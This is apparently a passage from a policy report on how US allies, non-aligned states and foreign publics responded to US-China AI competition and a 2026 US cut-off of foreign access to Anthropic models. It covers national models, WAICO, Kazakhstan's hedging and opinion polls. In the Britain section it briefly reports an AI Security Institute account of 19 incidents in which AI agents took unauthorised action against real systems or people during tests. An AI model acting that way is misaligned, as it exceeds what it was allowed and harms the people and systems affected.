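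That is a lot of public money, but not much compared with what the leading AI companies spend. If Noetra spent all of it on chips, at an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, it would get about 300,000, less than a third of what SpaceX already has at its Colossus 2 site. Private investors will add to the total, but Noetra also has to pay for engineers and electricity. Focusing on factory robots, where Japanese companies have their own data and customers, looks more realistic than trying to match the best American models.

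Japan's government is also an AI customer. About 180,000 officials can use its in-house AI service, Genai, in a pilot that began in May, according to The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants* (2026). The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of Japanese models on a Japanese cloud within that service.

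Japanese companies have more freedom to use Chinese models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that works with the defence ministry, built its Namazu model on models from Meta and DeepSeek, according to Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*. The government has warned that data sent to Chinese services falls under Chinese law, so @IT's *「Kimi K3」中国製オープンウェイトAIの衝撃* (2026) advises businesses to run the open weights themselves. Even then, the models' answers may be politically biased. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, an early study of the Japanese market, found that some Chinese models still gave answers that conformed to Beijing's political standards after Japanese companies had retrained them.

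### South Korea

South Korea has more to bargain with than most allies, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need and that Huawei is short of. But Seoul can't freely decide who gets it. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of the memory to China, and the rule covers Korean products because Korean factories use American technology.

South Korea is also building its own models. In August 2025 the government picked five teams to compete for public support, including the use of scarce chips, and in January 2026 it dropped two of them. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen in a model that was supposed to be Korean. The remaining models still depend on American hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and South Korean companies.

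In the week that Japan chose Noetra, South Korea announced public and private investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and chipmaking over several years, Khaleej Times reported. Most of that investment can't be counted as a response to the cut-off, because Samsung and SK Hynix would want more factories anyway while AI companies are buying all the memory they can get.

South Korea has also faced coercion from another American ally, Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the episode to show how ordinary trade can become leverage. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, which worked tolerably well because it already had a strong chemical industry. Few countries could replace a frontier AI model in the same way.

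### Britain

Britain has relied on American investment and on being useful to American labs. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American companies promised £31 billion for AI infrastructure in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Three months later, Washington suspended work on the deal because of disputes, largely unrelated to AI, over food standards and Britain's digital services tax. The companies' investments didn't depend on the deal, but the suspension showed that Washington was willing to use technology cooperation as leverage over a close ally.

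Britain offers expertise in return. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading American models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In July 2026 it published an account of 19 incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. American companies have good reason to want this work, and the British government learns things about frontier models that most other governments don't.

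Britain can't require developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU with such a legal requirement, and almost every testing body they studied lacked the power to act on its results. A British tester who finds a serious flaw in an American model can warn the company and the public but can't block the model's release. The order in June made no exception for Britain, despite the institute's work.

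The British government also has a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to spend. Liu compares the unit to a venture capital firm and cites its investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. That may be a good investment, but it does little to make Britain independent of American technology, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic.

### France and the European Union

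Among US allies, France has the strongest claim to an AI developer of its own, Mistral. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which became its largest shareholder. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. A contract like this gives Mistral steady income and protects the ministry from a foreign order to switch off the models it uses.

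Mistral still has far less compute than the frontier developers, and at the end of 2025 its open models were used far less than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, according to SpaceDaily. Public computing could help. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. But most of those chips will almost certainly be American designs, so the programme would protect European users better against losing access to a hosted model than against a ban on new chips.

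In the weeks before the EU joined Pax Silica, the European Commission adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the two as compatible because international cooperation will contribute to sovereignty. That makes sense for chips, since Europe can't build the whole supply chain alone. It is less convincing for models, where Europe's partner is also the one that cut it off. The package's laws still need approval from the European Parliament and member states.

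The EU does have one thing to offer or withhold, which is ASML's chipmaking machines. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe gets less bargaining power from them than it could because it has no cohesive semiconductor policy. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences and has restricted sales to China since 2019, largely at American request. Europe has never publicly threatened to withhold the machines to keep access to American models.

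### Restrictions on Chinese AI

Most allied bans apply only to a Chinese company's service or to government staff, so businesses can still download the model. Several came within weeks of DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. Italy blocked DeepSeek on 30 January over privacy. Taiwan barred it from government agencies and critical infrastructure the next day, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. South Korean ministries began blocking it on 5 February, according to Sun (2025). South Korea's privacy regulator had it removed from app stores for about two months.

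These governments mainly worried about where the data would go, so they had less reason to restrict downloads. Even the US government has only suggested banning Chinese open-weight models, as KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports, and American technology companies have objected.

Allies have had little need to ban Chinese AI chips, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Their most important chip restrictions are on exports to China. Japan and the Netherlands both tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, at a cost to their own companies. Accepting that cost is stronger evidence that they side with the United States than banning an app that few officials needed.

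### What changed after June 2026

Japan's first response came from its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who said the United States ought to explain the cut-off. She had also said that nothing had changed for the Japanese government and some financial institutions, which had rights to use Anthropic's AI under an agreement with the US Treasury, according to Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026).

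If so, a close ally had negotiated some protection. But ten days later, with Anthropic's model still suspended, Katayama announced that Japan's three largest banks could use an advanced AI tool from Google, as *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool* reported. This reduced the banks' dependence on Anthropic but not on the US government.

On 14 July Japan's cabinet adopted a revised AI plan. *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that it warns against relying too much on particular countries or companies. The plan also calls for government departments to actively use Japanese models (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026). That could become a significant source of revenue for Japanese developers, but the plan doesn't require any department to buy anything.

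Policy may have changed most in defence. Japan's government had been expected to adopt Palantir's Maven, the American system used to choose targets in Iran. In August, Japanese officials were instead considering putting a Japanese AI at the centre of military command and having it pass some tasks to advanced American models, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘AI 주권’ 움켜쥐나···일본, 자위대 중추에 자국산 AI 심는다*. The leading candidate was Sakana's Fugu. Sakana had used a Chinese open model in developing it, but planned to exclude Chinese models from its defence work and use only Japanese developers.

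In November, Japan's defence ministry called in its new AI policy for avoiding heavy dependence on any one vendor while staying able to work with allied forces, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*. Under the plan reported in August, the Japanese military would still have a working, though weaker, system after a cut-off. But officials gave secrecy as their main reason for the plan, so the June order may only have strengthened a case they already had.

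Japan has also sought other partners. It held its first high-level AI talks with France in June and agreed with India in July to cooperate on data centres and chips, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). The talks with India had begun in April.

Most of the large sums date from before the cut-off too. Japan had been planning its national model since 2025, and its fiscal year began in April, so the first payment to Noetra was probably in the budget already. The Commission had announced its sovereignty laws in 2025, and South Korea couldn't have arranged hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in two weeks. The June order gave supporters of these programmes a better argument, but there is little evidence that it produced much new money.

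Japan also remains exposed in cyber defence, where losing access to foreign AI would do the most harm. In September, Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at a Japanese insurer's think tank, said the country relied almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI used in this field (Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*).

### Does alignment secure access?

Some analysts think allies have no realistic alternative to American models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers should import frontier AI and adapt their economies to it, and warns them against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives". Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, thinks pursuing sovereignty will leave these countries on a "permanent periphery". Critics reply that every hospital or army that adopts an American model gives Washington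 more power over that country's government, and that Washington proved in June that it would use that power.

Alignment with the United States does seem to help a country get access to American models. When Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos Preview, ten days before the order, the 14 countries named in press reports were nearly all American allies. Japan's agreement with the US Treasury also suggests that alignment helps. Companies in these countries are also richer and run more of the world's important software, which would explain some of the pattern.

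Alignment with the United States did not protect any country's access. Britain, Japan and South Korea were founding members of Pax Silica, but the order applied to their citizens as it did to everyone else's. The Foundation for American Innovation itself lists durable access as an unsolved problem. The critics are therefore right about the danger, but their remedy isn't available yet because no ally can make a model as good as the ones it might lose. Japan's compromise for its military, to use American models but be able to operate without them, is probably the best option for now.

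Allied governments behave as if it matters who leads. After the cut-off, Japan turned to Google and its own companies, and planned to keep Chinese models out of military command. The EU signed an agreement with the US government, which had just cut it off. If allies cared only about price and reliability, the cut-off should have pushed some of them towards China, especially after Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later.

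This behaviour is compatible with the indifference claim, which allows a country to prefer one leader if it fears the other. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, and American troops help to defend Japan. The EU's behaviour is harder to explain by fear of China, which is far away, and Trump has threatened to take territory from an EU member. Fear of Russia may be a better explanation, since most EU countries rely on the United States for defence and so have reason to avoid quarrelling with it over software. American pressure also makes allies' behaviour hard to interpret, because a government that avoids Chinese AI for fear of punishment by Washington may not actually prefer an American lead.

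## How have non-aligned states and China's partners responded?

Most non-aligned states have kept dealing with both the United States and China, and this has done them little harm so far. They buy American chips when they can, run Chinese models when those are cheaper, and sign declarations that oblige them to do almost nothing. Kazakhstan has gone furthest, as the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, and the rival organisation that China launched in July 2026.

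### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Ethiopia. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the 37 countries belongs to NATO or the European Union.

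WAICO is independent of the United Nations and open to any state. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The list does not include inspecting or licensing AI systems.

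The concrete promises have come from China rather than from WAICO itself. At the launch, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if WAICO's other members took every place, each would get an average of about 27 a year. Cambodia's prime minister asked for better access to advanced models and computing power, which would be more valuable.

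Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thought WAICO seemed mostly to bring together work that China already did with individual countries. Little was known about its funding. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was more worried. He argued that by training officials and convening governments, WAICO could gradually lead them to regard state control of information as normal. Both could be right, since training courses can spread Chinese practices even if WAICO adds little money of its own.

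By November, 38 countries had signed the agreement and China had become the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. WAICO has also held its first meeting, in Beijing, but has done little else so far. Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

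### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica when its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and makes neither advanced chips nor frontier models, but it has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres. A deal from earlier in 2026 involving Nvidia could bring in as much as $10 billion for a cluster of data centres. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials cited by Business Standard. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is an upper limit on a plan for data centres, while the second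 is one year's investment across the whole economy.

Kazakhstan hopes Pax Silica will bring investment, technology partnerships and high-tech manufacturing. It also wants a say in the rules through WAICO, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host the organisation's Central Asian office. Beijing treated him as an important guest. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that Tokayev stood at Xi's right in the group photograph in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

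On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its statement on AI in June. The draft urged them to "choose deliberately" and ruled out belonging to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". In the text carried by The Jerusalem Post, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China, but Lazarus (2026), in *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*, described the aim as depriving China of chips, AI models and critical minerals. That would help explain the attention to a mineral exporter such as Kazakhstan.

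Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both resisted US pressure over AI development, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO and wants closer ties with Washington. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent its letter on the issue, but it made the same point publicly in October.

No penalty had become public by early December. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan among Pax Silica's 25 signatories in October. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the pact's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but this is weak evidence that Washington had begun to leave it out as punishment, because most of the pact's members, including all its EU members, didn't sign either.

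### Hedging and its price

Scholars of international relations have long distinguished between balancing, in which a state joins others against a powerful one, and bandwagoning, in which it sides with the powerful one. Hedging lies between the two. The Malaysian scholar Cheng-Chwee Kuik describes it as seeking insurance when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. A hedging state avoids taking sides. It does some things that please each power and others that protect it against that power, so that it has something to fall back on.

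Kazakhstan's version is more ambitious. Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Kazakhstan has tried both to limit its exposure to any one power and to turn its membership of many international groups into economic and political gains. The paper examines six sets of partners, including Russia, Europe, the Turkic states and the Gulf. Kazakhstan is therefore applying an existing policy to AI, and would have reasons to want good relations with the United States even if China had no AI industry.

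Hedging, like other insurance, costs money every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country relying only on American AI gets 100 points of benefit in a normal year and 20 in a year when Washington cuts it off. If it also maintains a Chinese alternative, the expense of duplicate equipment and training reduces its benefit by 10 points a year, so it gets 90 in a normal year, but it gets 70 in a year with a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 20% a year, relying on American AI alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 points on average, and hedging is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86.

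Hedging is slightly better in this case, but only if it doesn't provoke the cut-off. If using Chinese AI raised the chance of losing American AI to 40%, hedging would be worth 82 points and the country should choose a side. The State Department is trying to change that probability with its warning, which works only if governments believe Washington would carry it out. They have now watched Kazakhstan ignore it for several months.

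Having two suppliers doesn't help much if they supply different things. A government that buys police cameras from China and cloud computing from the United States can lose either one and have no replacement ready. In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, Guilherme Schneider warns that a Latin American city could come to depend so heavily on a foreign company's policing software that challenging it would risk the city's financing and future updates. Hedging requires a second system that can do the same job, which many governments can't afford.

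### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford to invest heavily in AI. Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund. Bilal Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi investment firm, argues in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that this money gives the Gulf states room to negotiate. He concedes the main weakness in this argument, which is that the Gulf states still have to buy their chips and frontier models from companies under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

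Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates combine American chips with Chinese AI models. Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, while its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model. The Emirates also use American chips, and one of their best-known national models is based on Alibaba's Qwen. This gives the United States much more power over both countries than China has, because they need new chips but can keep the models they have downloaded.

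The Emirates have moved closer to the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, and the government signed the San Francisco Declaration. In July the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after they supported the US side in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Those ties also exposed the Emirates to attack, and Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres there.

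### Indonesia, Singapore and India

Indonesia, which has nickel and copper to offer, has joined only the Chinese organisation, WAICO. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters that Indonesia should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". It is uncertain whether Indonesia can, because it would be joining Pax Silica after the State Department's warning, whereas Kazakhstan joined before it.

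Singapore started on the US side as a founding member of Pax Silica, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Singapore says it is also considering joining WAICO. It would be a better test of the warning than Kazakhstan, because Washington would lose more by expelling a major port and technology hub.

Membership has given Singapore limited protection. A day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department announced the new licence requirement for chip sales to Singapore and four other countries. Three of those, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, belong to WAICO, while the fourth, Thailand, had joined neither group by the summer. Kazakhstan is not on the list. The rule therefore seems to reflect Washington's fear of smuggling to China rather than which group a country has joined.

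India has come closer than Indonesia or Singapore to choosing a side in AI. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica and hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. It then signed the November declaration, and it has stayed out of WAICO. India made these choices even though Trump had raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in 2025.

Fear of China probably explains much of this. India and China dispute their border, where their soldiers fought a deadly clash in 2020. India also worries about supplies. China does about 60% of the world's rare earth mining and 90% of the processing, and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The newspaper argued that the pact should be judged by whether it changes how members get chips, minerals and energy infrastructure. Outside AI, India still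 hedges, for example by buying Russian weapons and belonging to the BRICS group with China.

### Pakistan and Togo

Pakistan is one of China's closest partners and gets most of its imported weapons from China. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the WAICO agreement in person, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Pakistan gave up very little by joining, because it had few American AI privileges to lose and could keep buying services from American companies. India is in Pax Silica, so the two neighbours have split much as their rivalry would predict. Pakistan's main reason to prefer a strong China is India, regardless of the price of Chinese chatbots.

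Togo, a low-income country in West Africa, had much less to bargain with. Its digital minister, Cina Lawson, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. Togo's economy produces roughly $10 billion a year, about the most that Kazakhstan's data-centre deal could be worth. Togo can't offer Nvidia a large market, and neither the US nor China would lose much if it stopped buying their AI.

Togo's vote at the United Nations counts as much as India's. Blablová thinks WAICO may help China mainly by giving it more partners and steadier support for its positions at the UN. If so, Togo might get some training and a weather-warning system in return for diplomatic support. That would be a reasonable exchange for Togo, but it wouldn't fix the problems that now limit its use of AI, such as unreliable electricity and expensive internet access. A richer African state can ask for more. Zambia, which mines copper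 and promoted AI training at the UN with China, is one of the largest recipients of the Chinese AI-related grants and loans counted by AidData.

### The Cold War comparison

Some states benefited from staying between the superpowers during the Cold War. Under Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, India refused to join either bloc. The Soviet Union helped it build a steel mill at Bhilai and a technical institute in Bombay. American universities helped set up another institute in Kanpur, and the US government sent large shipments of food. Critics called Nehru's policy equivocation. Baloch considers it a refusal to put either superpower's interests above India's, and thinks the Gulf states are now doing the same.

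Punishing a state for hedging could also backfire. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc and recognised Communist China. The Soviet Union paid for much of the dam instead and gained influence in Egypt that lasted more than a decade.

That worked for Egypt because the Soviet Union could supply a dam. If Washington withheld Nvidia's chips from Kazakhstan, China could offer models and loans, but few chips, since Huawei can't meet demand at home. For a country that mainly wants models, China is a much better substitute for the US. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that in June Saif Khan, a former US official, pointed to growing calls for AI sovereignty and expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin".

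A non-aligned state today can get AI from both powers more quickly than Nehru's India could get a steel mill, but Cold War aid was harder to take back. A steel mill kept producing steel after a quarrel with the government that had paid for it, at least until it needed foreign parts. A downloaded model also keeps working after a quarrel, but access to a hosted one can be cut off the same day.

### Is the room to hedge narrowing?

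Washington's rhetoric has clearly become less tolerant, but in practice states have lost less freedom to choose than the warnings suggest, because neither group requires much of its members and anyone can download a Chinese model without joining WAICO.

The pace at which states have joined WAICO is limited evidence of whether the warnings work. WAICO grew from 29 to 37 signatories in the second half of July, before Reuters reported the draft letter in mid-August, and had added only one more by November. Some governments may have decided joining was too risky. But the states most interested in a new organisation usually join early, so growth might have slowed even without the letter.

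China publicly takes the opposite line. In November its ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Washington was unlikely to accept, so the invitation was probably aimed at other countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the two powers differ because the United States already has many allies, while China has to win partners. That gives what Chan calls "swing countries" more influence.

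The larger danger to hedgers may be that China stops sharing its leading models. Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to them, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. Commercial pressure could have the same effect. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, pointed out in the CEIAS discussion that Chinese labs struggle to make money from models that anyone can use freely. If China stopped releasing strong models, Saudi Arabia would still have its American chips but fewer good models to run on them.

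Hedging doesn't show that a state is indifferent to who leads, because a government that cared a great deal would also hedge if it couldn't predict the winner or affect the result. What a country gives up is better evidence of its preferences. G42 gave up Huawei equipment for Nvidia chips, which suggests that the Emirates put access to the best hardware ahead of their ties with China. India, which has the most to fear in this group from a Chinese lead, gave up some of its neutrality. Both choices fit the indifference claim, which allows for exactly these two motives, access to the best hardware and fear of a Chinese lead.

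Kazakhstan has given up nothing yet, and its government talks much more about investment and rules than about which power should win. But it has a reason to care how the race ends, because its position is valuable only while Washington and Beijing both want its minerals and its signature on agreements. If either pulled so far ahead that it no longer needed partners, Kazakhstan would have much less to bargain with.

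## Which leader do people and researchers in other countries favour?

No published survey appears to have asked people in other countries whether they want the United States or China to lead in AI. Pollsters have asked whom people trust to regulate it, who they think is ahead and which side Europe should take, and there is no clear favourite in the answers. In most of the poorer countries polled in 2026, people trusted China at least as much as the United States, while most Europeans pick the United States if they have to choose. The pattern among AI researchers is different, as they have drawn closer to Chinese colleagues, even in Taiwan and India.

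### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 13,696 adults in 12 places how much they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Across the 12 places, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU. The medians give each place equal weight, so Singapore counts as much as Pakistan, which has roughly 40 times as many people.

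China was trusted more than both the United States and the EU only in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Singaporeans trusted China and the EU most. People in Ghana, Peru and Colombia trusted China and the United States about equally, and in Chile and Thailand all three scored about the same. The United States came first only in the Philippines.

Fear of China may explain the Philippine result, although Malaysia also has a dispute with China in the South China Sea and trusts China most. Thailand, a US treaty ally like the Philippines, has no favourite.

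People's general opinion of a country is a better guide to whether they trust it to regulate AI. Among Peruvians who view China favourably, 57% trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who view it unfavourably. Pew Research Center found the same link in all 12 places. Many respondents were probably saying whether they liked a country rather than judging its AI rules, which few people know much about. In the typical middle-income country, 28% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, according to Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

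A year earlier, Pew Research Center asked the same questions elsewhere and got a different ranking (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Places surveyed | 25 | 12 |
| High-income countries among them | 16 | 2 |
| Median trust in the EU | 53% | 34% |
| Median trust in the United States | 37% | 35% |
| Median trust in China | 27% | 43% |

China's two medians come from entirely different sets of places, so the 16-point rise in a year doesn't show that trust in China grew. The 2025 survey included much of Europe, as well as Japan, where only 7% of adults trusted China to regulate AI. It also included Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where more people trusted China than distrusted it. China's median would have been higher that year if Pew had surveyed more countries like those four and fewer like Japan.

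The EU's lower score in 2026 is harder to explain. The 2025 survey included nine EU members among its 25 countries, while the 2026 survey covered 12 places, none of them in the EU. But even among the non-EU countries, the 2025 median was 48%.

Trust in China may really have risen too. Pew's more general questions, which do allow comparisons over time, show opinion moving towards China. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in 25 of 36 places, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 2026, while the reverse was true in six. The United States had usually been ahead in earlier years. The interviews took place between February and May, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher quoted in IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, thought that improving views of China in middle-income countries had probably contributed to the high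 trust in China on AI. Pew would have to ask the AI question again in the same countries to find out how much.

Even a reliable trend wouldn't show who people want to lead, because a person can trust both powers or neither. In 2025, for example, at least six in ten Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more people in each country trusted China than distrusted it.

Many people trust their own government most to control AI. In 2025, the median for trust in one's own country was 55%, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, according to IT-Online. In half of the places Pew Research Center surveyed in 2026, people trusted their own country more than China, the United States or the EU. About eight in ten did so in Pakistan and Bangladesh, but only four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A Pakistani who expects their government to control AI well may not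 much mind who builds it, or may want China to lead because of Pakistan's rivalry with India. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these views.

### Who people think is ahead, and whose models they trust

A June 2026 poll by Public First, a London consultancy, separated a country's perceived strength in AI from trust in its models. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, eight of them advanced economies and seven emerging ones, according to GZERO Media (2026). In 11 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI capability and innovation than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States itself, Japan, India and Vietnam. Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, gives figures for five countries:

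| Country | Say China is ahead | Say the US is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% |
| Britain | 44% | 26% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% |
| France | 40% | 27% |
| United States | 24% | 51% |

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in the 11 countries, but fewer than half of people named China in each of the four foreign countries in the table. Many said they didn't know. China does lead in open-weight models and factory robots, but not in the best models or compute.

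Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China. People there may follow Chinese technology more closely than Canadians do, or they may be reluctant to credit a rival. The poll results are consistent with either explanation.

A second survey gives reason to be careful with all these figures. Later in June, Pew asked 3,488 Americans which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China while 12% said the United States (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Public First had found Americans favouring their own country by two to one. Pew let people answer that the two were about equally advanced, which 18% did, or that they weren't sure, which 33% did. Those options help explain why so few people chose the United States, but not why a larger share chose China than in the Public First poll. If two polls in the same month can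 disagree this much about Americans, a 13-point Chinese lead in Canada or France is weak evidence of what people there think.

Trust in AI models followed a different order. Public First subtracted the percentage of people who distrusted a country's models from the percentage who trusted them. Japan ranked first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8 (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Few people outside Japan have used a Japanese chatbot, so Japan's score probably reflects the reputation of the country and its products.

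China's poor score is compatible with Pew's 2026 result. Only Singapore was in both polls, and they measured different things. One measured trust in governments to write rules, and the other measured trust in companies' models with personal data.

People don't always act on their distrust, either. The Next Web reports that 19% of non-Americans said they distrusted American models, but most people who distrusted them were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This fits the claim that people are indifferent to which country leads, but they may also be using American models because they have no good alternative.

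Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models on 12 June. Pew had finished its international interviews on 13 May, and Public First's results were out by 16 June, so neither poll is much use for judging how the ban affected foreign opinion.

### Which side Europeans would take

Pew has asked only people in the United States how important it is for the country to be the world's leader in AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said it was extremely or very important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

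The nearest equivalent abroad is *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), from IE University in Spain, which surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries in October 2025. It told respondents that the United States and China were competing for economic and technological dominance, then asked, "Who would you prefer Europe to side with?" In response, 71% chose the United States and 29% chose China, compared with 86% and 14% in 2023.

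Support for the United States fell in all ten countries, but each had only about 300 respondents, so the small declines may be due to chance. The share of Spaniards choosing the United States fell much further, from 80% to 47%, leaving a narrow majority for China. Young Europeans were also more willing to choose China, and nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 24 did so.

This was a forced choice, and Europeans answer differently when they can stay out of the contest. In a survey of nine EU countries published that December by the French magazine Le Grand Continent, 55% wanted to keep the same distance from both powers. A fifth preferred to align with the United States and 4% with China, according to The Star's *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China* (2025). Spain had the highest share preferring the United States, at 25%, although it was the most pro-Chinese country in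 IE University's survey. Le Grand Continent's survey asked about alignment in general, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But much of the 29% for China probably came from people who were rejecting Washington and didn't want to side with Beijing either.

A 2026 survey by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Europeans call for greater independence*, fits that reading. It found that 58% of Europeans no longer saw the United States as a trustworthy partner, but it found no shift towards China.

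IE University also asked whether people would accept higher prices for technology products to reduce reliance on China, and 40% said yes. The figure was 53% in Germany and 25% in Italy. If those who said yes meant it, they care about more than cheap access to technology, perhaps because they fear what dependence would allow Beijing to do. Fewer would probably accept higher prices in practice, though, because answering a survey doesn't commit them to paying.

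### Where researchers' ties are moving

Researchers choose whom to work with and whose papers to cite, and published papers record both choices. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus 1.2 million papers in other fields that cite them. For each year, it builds one network of countries linked by joint papers and another linked by citations.

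Raw counts would be misleading because some countries publish far more than others. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but France accounted for about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's. The researchers therefore compared each real network with 500 random ones in which every country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total of joint papers or citations. The strength of a tie is

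z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation

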